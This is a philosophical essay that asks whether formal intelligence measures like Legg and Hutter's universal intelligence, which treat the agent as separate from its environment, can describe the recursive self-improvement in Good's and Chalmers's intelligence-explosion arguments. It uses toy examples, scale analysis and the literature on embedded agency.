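# Can intelligence measures that separate the agent from its environment describe recursive self-improvement?

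## Universal intelligence and the argument that needs a measure

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system produces a more capable AI system, which then does the same. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and he expected an "explosion" at that point. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument the form that people still quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

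Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, formalizes the argument and explains why one such step should lead to another. Suppose people built the first machine of this kind. If it is better than people at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The new machine is in the same position. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the sequence as AI₁, AI₂, AI₃ and so on, where a system may produce the next by improving its own files or by building an entirely new system. Both routes fall under what can be called the self-improvement premise, the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system will produce a more intelligent one, which will do the same in turn.

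Calling one system more intelligent than another requires a standard of comparison. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that some measure gives an intelligence value to arbitrary systems. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what the growing quantity should be. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and even if they agreed on how to rank all AI systems, they would still have to choose what number to give each one. That choice can change how fast progress appears to be. The Elo ratings of chess programs, for example, have risen roughly in a straight line, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, which has grown exponentially. Several recent models of self-improvement avoid the difficulty by tracking how efficiently an AI uses its computers. As Ord remarks, these models describe an explosion of efficiency, and nobody has yet modelled one of intelligence.

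### One word in two premises

Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI need a premise about danger as well as one about growth in intelligence. The danger premise is usually that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, so a machine far more intelligent than us might pursue ends that are disastrous for us. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise. In the growth premise it means general intelligence, the kind that people have, only more of it, while in the danger premise it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. A generally intelligent machine could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so the danger premise looks doubtful for such a machine. Purely instrumental intelligence does go with any goal, but superhuman Go programs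 have it within their game and are not dangerous. If each premise is true only in its own sense of the word, the conclusion does not follow.

A formal measure keeps the meaning of "intelligence" fixed from one premise to the next, but it does not make the premises true. Müller and Cannon classify the definition behind universal intelligence, the best-known measure, as instrumental. That definition fits the premise about danger. To support the premise about growth, someone still has to show that the same quantity rises when machines design machines.

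In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use universal intelligence to give some formal grounding to the scale from human-level AI to superintelligence, though they say they do not apply the score literally. They list recursive improvement as one of four ways to move up that scale. Whether anyone could apply the score literally to a system that rewrites itself depends on what exactly the score measures.

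### The parts of the measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the phrase "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then formalized each part of the phrase mathematically.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns sending each other symbols. The agent sends an action from a finite set, such as left, right, up and down. The environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Rewards take the place of stated goals, much as they do in animal testing, where a trainer can't explain a task to a dog but can give it food when it does the right thing. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but what it has to do to get that reward depends on the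 environment. It may have to win a game in one and solve a puzzle in another.

The history is the sequence of observations, rewards and actions so far, written o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ and so on, with the environment going first. A policy, π, gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. A deterministic program is the special case in which one action has probability 1 for each history. Legg and Hutter treat the agent as only its policy and leave open how it arrives at its actions. Their examples of what π could be include an incomputable function and a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. The environment, μ, likewise gives the probability of each next observation and reward for every possible history. The agent and the environment affect each other only through the history, which presupposes that they are separate.

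A coin game from the same paper illustrates these parts. In each round the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1. With fair coins, a guess of 1 is right half the time and a guess of 0 or 2 only a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess 1. If the coins are strongly biased, an agent that counts the heads and adjusts its guesses will do better than one that always guesses 1. Such an agent learns, but it still has a single policy. Its guesses change because the policy takes the history as input, and the history grows each round.

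The next part is V(π, μ), the value of a policy π in an environment μ. It is the total reward the agent can expect, averaged over all the histories that π and μ might produce together. The interaction may go on forever, so the total must be kept finite. The common solution is to discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every cycle of delay. Legg and Hutter decided against this because the choice of γ also determines how far ahead it is useful to plan. With γ = 0.95 the limit is about 20 cycles, and for any limit, some tasks require planning further ahead. They instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1 without discounting.

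Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to include every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more to simple environments. They measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on some fixed reference machine (a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer). A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while most irregular strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. An environment μ receives the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight.

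Legg and Hutter justify favouring simplicity by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but an IQ test would mark 58 as wrong. Legg and Hutter conclude that using the razor well is part of being intelligent, and that a measure should on average reward it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes universal intelligence as a scalar measure of performance in decision making and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind it.

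With the weights in place, the universal intelligence of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments. In words, take the reward that the policy can expect in each environment, multiply it by the weight of that environment, and add up the results.

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess, and chess is one environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter place it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations. Agents that remember more of the history or look further ahead rank higher still. It is usually hard to prove which of two complicated agents scores higher.

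AIXI, an agent that Hutter had defined in earlier work, achieves the maximum score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is. It gives simpler hypotheses higher starting probabilities, revises these probabilities as the history grows, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward over the whole mixture. Other agents can beat it in particular environments, but Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI has the highest possible weighted average performance over all of them. No computer can run AIXI, because K is not computable.

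*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) addresses whether a bounded scale rules out an intelligence explosion. Υ lies between 0 and 1, and no agent can pass AIXI, so at face value an explosion is impossible. But if a chess program improves steadily towards perfect play, with a strength I that approaches 1, its progress is finite on that scale and infinite on the scale 1/(1 − I). Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, but allows that among agents close to AIXI a tiny lead in Υ might determine which of them survives. Nobody knows where people stand on the scale. Good's argument requires only that machines could leave us very far behind, which they could do without ever reaching the top if we are near the bottom.

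Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition and say that it is not a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn it into one. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language, ran each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent earned. This procedure applies the weights automatically, because a program that is one bit longer is half as likely to be generated. They had to change parts of the definition, discarding any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle and replacing the limit on total reward with trials of a fixed length. They also warn that the choice of reference machine can considerably affect the scores of limited agents. In a language built around lists, for example, environments with a list structure have short programs and so count for more.

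*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) simplifies further by replacing the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite number of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. This sum is small enough to work out by hand.

### A toy case with two environments

Suppose two environments, A and B, each run for 100 cycles. In every cycle, the environment shows a 0 or a 1, the program answers with a 0 or a 1, and the answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. The value V is the expected average reward per cycle.

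In A the observation is always 0, and action 0 earns the reward. In B the observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the program earns the reward by repeating it. If A has complexity K = 1 and B has K = 2, their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. Dividing both by their sum, 3/4, gives normalised weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, so a program that earns every reward scores 1.

Program P0 outputs 0 whatever it observes. This is right every time in A, and in B it is right when the random bit is 0, on average 50 cycles out of 100. Its score is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.833.

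Program P1 outputs whatever bit it has just observed. In A it observes 0 and answers 0, and in B it repeats the random bit, so it earns every reward in both. Its score is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 1. No program can score higher, so P1 corresponds to AIXI in the full theory.

| Program | Value in A (weight 2/3) | Value in B (weight 1/3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0: always output 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.833 |
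| P1: repeat the observation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output a random bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The size of the gap between P0 and P1 depends on the weights. If A and B counted equally, for example, P0 would score 0.75. But P1 scores as high as P0 in A and higher in B, so it ranks above P0 under any weights that give B some share of the total. Someone who rejects Occam's razor or picks a different reference machine can still agree that P1 is an improvement on P0.

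The example uses 1 and 2 as values of K to keep the arithmetic short. Real values would be larger, since even an environment as simple as A would take more than one bit to describe on any ordinary reference machine. No algorithm can compute K for every environment.

P0 and P1 differ in a single instruction, which is "output 0" in P0 and "output the observation" in P1. A programmer could quickly change the first into the second, and so could a program with access to its own code. P0 might change that instruction partway through its 100 cycles and carry on as P1, which would be self-modification. Or it might leave itself alone and write P1 as a new program for another computer to run, which would make P1 its successor. Good's argument works only if at least one of these counts as a gain in intelligence. But Υ assigns a number to a policy, 0.833 to the one P0 follows and 1 to the one P1 follows.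 What happens to this number if P0 turns into P1, or builds it?

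## What the self-improvement premise requires of a measure

Chalmers sets out the argument for an intelligence explosion in enough detail to show how it uses the numbers for P0 and P1. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Chalmers expects AI within centuries and AI+ within decades after that, since people can usually improve on a method that has just worked. He uses Good's reasoning for the step from AI+ to AI++.

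Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, which may be human. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them, and count one system as significantly more intelligent than another if it leads by at least δ. Each AIₙ₊₁ after that is a system that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument then has three premises:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n, if there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
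3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

A defeater is anything that stops a system from using a capacity it has, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build successors. Premise 1 is true by definition, and premise 3 is only the claim that enough steps add up to a large distance. Premise 2 rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. AI₁ is ahead of AI₀ by δ, so by the thesis the best system AI₁ can design is at least δ ahead of the best AI₀ can design. Since AI₀ designed AI₁, it follows that AI₁ can design a system at least δ ahead of itself. The same reasoning applies to whatever AI₁ designs.

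In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers repeats a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in one of his audiences offered. A superteacher is defined as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would accept this. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain probably sets a limit. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so Good's argument is better only if proportionality holds for designing machines but not for teaching.

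Chalmers also assumes that the measure gives a value to arbitrary systems, that it depends only on behaviour, and that an increase in speed alone doesn't count as an increase in intelligence. The second assumption lets him set aside the objection that a machine might act intelligently without understanding anything. Universal intelligence fits the last two assumptions well, because Υ depends only on the policy and counts cycles of interaction instead of seconds. P1 therefore scores 1 on both a slow computer and a fast one.

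### The argument without intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single property that a measure could capture, so Chalmers gives a second version of the argument. It works for any cognitive capacity, such as programming ability, that helps a system create other systems with more of that capacity. He defines a parameter as a function from cognitive systems to positive real numbers, and he uses G for the parameter that grows. For any system x, G′(x) is the highest value of G among the systems that x can create, which can be called x's creation capacity. If G is programming ability, G′(x) is the programming ability of the best programmer that x could build.

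One parameter strictly tracks another if a rise in the first always comes with at least a proportionate rise in the second. In symbols, G strictly tracks G′ if, whenever G(a) > G(b),

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Chalmers requires this relation to hold only for systems downstream from x, meaning those that x could reach through a sequence of creations with ever-increasing values of G. He calls G self-amplifying relative to x if G′(x) > G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ downstream from x.

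Suppose G is self-amplifying relative to us, we score 100, and the best system we can build scores 110. We build it and call it AI₁. It scores 10% more than we do, so by strict tracking the best system it can build scores at least 121, 10% more than the best we can build. With no further assumptions, it follows that this system can build one that scores at least 133, and so on.

People care about an explosion mainly because of other capacities, such as doing science, making weapons or bringing about peace. Chalmers calls such a capacity H and requires only a weaker link between G and H. G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. H might lag far behind G and still eventually reach any level. Even this link may not hold for some capacities. Chalmers doubts that better designers will be happier, but he finds it more plausible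 that they will be better at creating happy systems, which is enough for his purposes. The premise about danger that Müller and Cannon examine concerns one such H, skill at reaching arbitrary goals. A measure of G supports that premise only if G has a link of this kind to that skill.

### Four requirements

The deduction works only if every system in the chain has a value of G. The chain starts with AI₀, which in practice means a laboratory or a whole research community, since no single person builds an advanced AI system. It continues through the machines that follow, including any that rewrite their own code. Υ assigns values to policies, so each system must have a policy that one can identify as its own.

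The values before and after a change must also be comparable. A shared ranking is not enough for that, because strict tracking is a claim about ratios. For example, the ratio of P1's score to P0's is 1.2 if environment A counts twice as much as B, and 1.33 if they count equally. People who disagree about the reference machine could therefore agree that each system in a chain improves on the one before but disagree about whether the improvements are proportionate.

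G′ has a value only if there is a fact about what each system can create. A simple program can list all possible programs in order of length. Given unlimited time, it will print P1 and every more capable program that any computer could run. If printing a program counts as creating it, this lister has the highest possible G′. A usable definition therefore has to limit time and computing power, and probably has to require that the creator can pick out the good program from the others. Chalmers says that a system with a capacity will use it if it has enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, but he admits that the line between unfavourable circumstances and a missing capacity is blurry. He also excludes evolution, in which less intelligent creatures gave rise to more intelligent ones, because he means creation by a more direct mechanism.

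A time limit makes speed matter again. If a computer runs the same policy twice as fast, its Υ stays the same, but it can test twice as many designs in a year, so its creation capacity for that year may be higher. Chalmers grants in his reply that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. Most people would call such a being more intelligent than us, even if its algorithms were no better than ours.

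The remaining requirement is that G tracks G′. Someone who proposes a measure can meet the other three by defining which systems it covers, what scale it uses and what counts as creating. Once those definitions are fixed, whether G tracks G′ depends on the systems themselves. The same is true of the starting condition that G′ exceeds G in our own case, and of the link from G to H.

The two programs from the toy case show how tracking could fail. Suppose one computer follows P0 in A and B, and outside those environments it can write P1 onto a disk. Another computer follows P1, but the best program it can write is P0. The second computer's G is 1, which is 20% higher than the first's 0.833, but its G′ is 0.833, which is 17% lower than the first's 1. Both measures are well defined here, but they rank the two computers in opposite orders.

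Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, quotes a similar complaint from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks the argument confuses intelligence at a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. In Chalmers's notation, these are G and G′. Chalmers doesn't confuse them, since he defines them separately and states the link between them as a premise. But Walsh is right that measuring one does not measure the other.

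### Percentages, ceilings and scales

How far a chain goes depends on the size of the gains, whether they persist, and the measurement scale. If each generation scores 10% higher than the one before, the system after 50 generations scores about 117 times as much as the first. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase over the human level as a possible threshold for AI++, which a chain with 10% gains passes in the 49th generation.

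If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, there are still infinitely many improvements, but the total levels off at about 1.21 times the starting value. The philosopher and AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replies that he had already ruled out such a series, because by definition each AIₙ₊₁ exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. That is a fair defence of the deduction, but the argument then depends entirely on premise 2. If real gains shrink like this, at some point no system qualifies as AIₙ₊₁.

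A ceiling on Υ also stops the chain. Υ cannot exceed 1, and its true maximum, AIXI's score, may be lower. A chain that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.974 after seven gains of 10%, and an eighth would take it past 1. A hundredfold increase in Υ is possible only from a score of 0.01 or less. So if people already score above 0.01, AI++ in the sense of a hundredfold increase cannot exist on this scale.

| Generation | Gains of 10%, from 1 | Halving gains, from 1 | Gains of 10% in Υ, from 0.5 | The same systems on 1/(1 − Υ) |
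|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.550 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 0.605 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.21 | 0.974 | 39.0 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.21 | impossible | – |
| 50 | 117.39 | 1.21 | impossible | – |

The last column uses the scale from Hutter's chess example, 1/(1 − I). The step from the sixth to the seventh generation is a 10% gain in Υ, like all the others, but on the new scale the value more than quadruples, from 8.8 to 39. The new scale also has no upper limit. Fifty gains of 10% on it, starting from 2, would lead to about 235, which corresponds to a Υ of 0.996. The ceiling on Υ therefore shows that the self-improvement premise can't be about constant percentage gains in Υ over a long chain, but it doesn't refute the premise.

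A change of scale can also make a successful argument fail. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not. For example, if a chain of systems starts at G = 10 and gains 10% per generation, the base-10 logarithm of G starts at 1 and rises by about 0.041 per generation. That rise is a gain of 4.1% at first but only 1.4% by the 50th generation, so the gains are no longer proportionate. The same systems that achieve a hundredfold increase in G in 49 generations take 2,392 generations to achieve a hundredfold increase in its logarithm.

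To identify what survives such changes of scale, Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. G and its logarithm are similar, so a chain that passes every level on one will pass every level on the other, though it may take longer. Υ and 1/(1 − Υ) are not similar, since Υ stays below 1 while 1/(1 − Υ) can go to infinity. Ord gives an example from engineering. A machine that gets 99% of its tasks right fails on average once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in 1,000. As reliability approaches 100%, the mean time between failures goes to infinity. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from how one measures. The machine itself merely stops making mistakes at tasks of that kind.

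To choose among the scales, Chalmers restricts his argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence that people would recognise a hundredfold increase as superintelligence. That is reasonable, but it means that a formal measure can't replace intuition here. Υ ranks policies once someone has chosen a reference machine, but its definition doesn't determine whether a score of 0.97 is a little better than 0.89 or four times as good.

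A more radical objection is that real numbers may be the wrong scale. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, points out that on any scale of real numbers, endlessly repeated gains of a fixed size eventually pass every level. This property of real numbers has nothing to do with intelligence. He imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing other agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, while deliberately keeping all of them less intelligent than itself. Ordinal numbers can describe this case. The designed agents could have the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the master could have the level ω, which comes after all the finite numbers. Premise 3 would then fail even though the gains never shrank.

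Alexander then defines an ordinal measure for idealised agents that only state mathematical facts. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a valid notation in the form of a computer program. He proves that if one agent knows another's code and knows that the other states only truths, it has the higher level, because it can use all the ordinals the other agent knows to construct a notation for a larger one. On this measure, a designer that fully understands and trusts its successor is always more intelligent than the successor, so the chain can't even begin.

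This is only an argument against taking G′ > G for granted. The measure covers no ability except knowledge of ordinals, and the proof applies only to designers that know their successor is truthful. A designer that builds a successor by trial and error, and trusts it because it has passed many tests, may not know this. Alexander allows an exception for two designers who each write half of the code and keep their halves secret from each other. He concludes that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion" of sufficiently advanced AI, which is about as much as the theorem supports.

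### How long the gains would have to last

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answers briefly that a 10% increase in the relevant capacities would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a further increase of more than 10%. As evidence, he says that the difference in design capacities between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

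Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this far too little to support the thesis. As he formulates it, the thesis is that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, but doubts that it will grow this way. The comparison with Turing samples a single point early in the history of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it cannot show that gains stay proportionate through many rounds of improvement. It also shifts from intelligence to design capacity, which is again the gap between G and G′. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

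Thorstad gives several general reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If programmers can't speed up the steps that take a tenth of an algorithm's running time, they can make the algorithm at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Energy, capital and the laws of physics also limit growth. These reasons don't rule out a long chain of improvements, and Thorstad doesn't claim they do. He thinks that a claim of sustained growth over many orders of magnitude needs strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

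Another of Thorstad's reasons depends on the choice of scale. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, and he infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. But the survey measured chess and Go by Elo rating, the logarithmic scale in Ord's example, on which exponential progress looks linear. The results for these games therefore show diminishing returns only if Elo is the right scale, and the scale used in each of the other fields would need the same check. Thorstad has a good reply available, since he also asks what his opponents mean by intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grew in proportion has to explain in what sense computers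 became 33 million times more intelligent, and why that sort of intelligence would make them better at designing their successors.

Chalmers doubts that the proportionality thesis holds for all possible systems and all the way to infinity, but he has a fallback that requires much less. It needs only some class of systems, φ, such that we can build an AI+ in φ and each AIₙ in φ can produce an AIₙ₊₁ that is also in φ. The thesis can apply to one particular value of δ, and the chain can stop after k generations, where k might be 100. A hundredfold increase within 100 generations would require a gain of about 4.7% in each. Growth can slow later without undermining this version, provided it lasts long enough. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an assessment of recent criticism by philosophers, reaches a similar position. It considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but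 finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could, within a short time, change what AI models can do in ways that matter for safety.

Because of the restriction to a class, G only has to cover systems in φ rather than arbitrary ones, and G′ only has to count successors in φ. For Υ, the obvious choice of φ is the class of systems that fit Legg and Hutter's framework of agent and environment. Whether an AI that edits its own files can belong to that class depends on exactly what the framework separates.

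## What it means for agent and environment to be separate

Legg and Hutter's framework resembles two computers, one for the agent and one for the environment, connected only by a cable that carries actions and percepts. Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the usual formal version of this setup as a pair of Turing machines. It contrasts such an agent with a person, who is made of the same kind of atoms as the rest of the universe.

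The word "Cartesian" refers to Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), also compare the framework with dualism about the mind, and they propose an alternative framework closer to physicalism, the view that minds are physical like everything else. Hutter, who invented AIXI, accepts the comparison. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and Wyeth call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because, although its actions adapt to what it observes, its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment overwrites it. They mention that AIXI is often compared to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player.

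Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a game player called Alexei, who can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. They call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic". Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store a detailed model of all of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and she can reason about herself and improve herself. These four features are connected. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts.

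Emmy's features describe the situation of an agent. To see which systems Υ can score, it is more useful to list what the dualistic framing assumes:

1. The environment cannot read or write the agent's code.
2. The agent's computation happens elsewhere, on a machine outside the environment.
3. Actions and percepts are the only channel between the two.
4. The agent never ends, so every history has a next action.
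5. The goal arrives from outside, as rewards that the agent's code does not define.

The toy case with P0 and P1 fits all five. Its limit of 100 cycles doesn't count as a death, because the trial stops at that point whatever the program does.

### An anvil, an update and a hot computer

The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* quotes a prediction by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AIXI and AIXItl "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens. (AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length.) Suppose a robot with its computer on board does this. The robot's camera records the falling anvil, and those images are ordinary percepts. But the impact bypasses the camera and destroys the stored code and the processor that runs it, so the robot takes no further action. Of the five assumptions, only the one about the goal still holds.

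An update from a programmer is a milder example. Advice that the programmer types and the system reads as an observation is ordinary input to the policy, but replacing the code changes the computation itself. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* makes the same distinction with a psychedelic mushroom, which alters the computations that the eater thinks with as well as showing the eater new things. Orseau and Ring give the example of people updating an agent with new sensors or more efficient code, and point out that AIXI and AIXItl cannot predict such an update even in principle. New sensors would also change the set of possible observations, which the framework keeps fixed.

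In the toy case, suppose a programmer replaces P0 with P1 after 20 of the 100 cycles. In environment A, the computer earns every reward. In B, it earns half the rewards for the first 20 cycles and all of them for the remaining 80, an average of 0.9. Its weighted total is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.967, which matches neither P0's score (0.833) nor P1's (1).

A programmer can edit code that runs on a distant machine, so an update need not violate the assumption that the computation happens elsewhere, but it may violate the assumption about the goal. Many systems store some description of their objective in their code. If the programmer changes that description, the system starts working towards something else while the environment keeps giving the same rewards as before.

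The third case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in its introduction to a simulated world for studying self-modifying agents. An agent that reasons about the world in the dualistic framing could not understand that heat might cause errors in its memory. Suppose the heat comes from the agent's own heavy computation. The agent has then affected itself just by computing, without outside interference, and neither the heat nor a flipped bit in its memory is an action or a percept.

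Two programs with the same policy can therefore fare differently. One version of P1 copies the observed bit at once, while another does a billion pointless calculations first. Both have a score of 1, but in a badly cooled computer the second might corrupt its memory and start giving wrong answers. Orseau and Ring add that an embedded agent might learn to improve the device that runs it, an effect that AIXI can neither predict nor control.

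### Computing power is a separate matter

AIXI has three distinct properties: it is separate from its environment, it has unlimited computing power, and it is uncomputable. Playing chess by examining every possible game is computable, though it would take far more time than anyone has, whereas no program can compute AIXI exactly.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI is a poor foundation for real systems "not because it's an uncomputable idealization, but because it's Cartesian". AIXItl supports his diagnosis because it is computable but still has no hypothesis under which damage to its hardware would change how it chooses its actions. Bounded optimality, a standard met by the best program a given machine can run, also limits time and memory but keeps the agent outside the environment.

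Orseau and Ring's definitions show that one can also remove the separation in stages. Their "space-embedded" agent stores its code and memory in the environment, which can rewrite both, but an infinitely powerful device outside the environment does the computing. The environment does the computing only for their "space-time-embedded" agent.

| Agent | Can the environment rewrite its code? | What computes it? | Limit on computing |
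|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | A separate device | None |
| AIXItl | No | A separate device | Fixed time and program length |
| Space-embedded agent | Yes | A separate device | None, unless one adds a limit |
| Space-time-embedded agent | Yes | The environment | Whatever the environment allows |

If the environment computes the agent, the agent can't have more memory or computing power than the environment has. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) builds on this fact. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can in principle keep enlarging an agent until its capacity exceeds the environment's, but an embedded agent always has less capacity than the environment that contains it. Limiting AIXI's computing resources, however, does not embed it in its environment, so pointing to a computable approximation of AIXI doesn't answer an objection about separation.

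### Scoring a system and the system's model of itself

Discussions of embedded agents often conflate whether an outside evaluator can score the system correctly with whether the system can represent itself as part of the world.

Most of Bensinger's post, *The Problem with AIXI*, is about the second question. The post is a dialogue between a critic of AIXI and a defender. The critic grants that AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory chips, but says it would still treat its future choices as independent of those chips. The defender suggests training AIXI with small punishments whenever it approaches something dangerous. The critic replies that AIXI would then learn to predict what its programmers punish, which is not always what would destroy it. This is a real difficulty for someone who wants to build a robot on AIXI's principles. But whichever of them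 is right, an observer can still record how much reward the robot collected before the anvil hit it.

An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so it faces a problem of self-reference. Orseau and Ring's measure avoids this problem by assessing agents from the evaluator's point of view. It assigns each agent a value under the computing limits that the environment imposes, and the best agent is the one with the highest value, whether or not it has a model of itself.

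A system can also model itself without being open to change. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) contrasts "decoupled" agents, which predict only their percepts, with embedded agents, which also predict their own actions. An embedded agent can recognise that a copy of itself will probably choose as it does, and can therefore cooperate with the copy in a prisoner's dilemma, where a decoupled agent would defect. But the paper explicitly excludes policies that the agent or the environment modifies. Conversely, a programmer can replace P0 in seconds, even though P0 has no model of anything.

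Reflective AIXI is a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses include environments that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as an excellent approach to embeddedness, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it treats recursive self-improvement.

### Where the agent ends

All five assumptions presuppose that someone has already decided what counts as the agent. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to this starting point. Legg and Hutter's definition measures how well a finished agent with a clear boundary achieves goals. It leaves out the processes by which something becomes distinct from its surroundings and comes to have goals. Weinbaum and Veitas think both processes can involve intelligence. In their view, the environment doesn't really "give" rewards, since its states are favourable or unfavourable only relative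 to goals the agent already has.

Weinbaum and Veitas overstate their case when they say that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, a shared world combined with the policies of all the other agents in it is an ordinary environment from the remaining agent's point of view. Υ can include that environment if those policies are computable. The complaint about boundaries is harder to dismiss. But Weinbaum and Veitas's alternative, intelligence as an open-ended process, gives no numbers to compare, and they concede that nobody can ever speak of it clearly. That makes it unsuitable as the G in Chalmers's argument.

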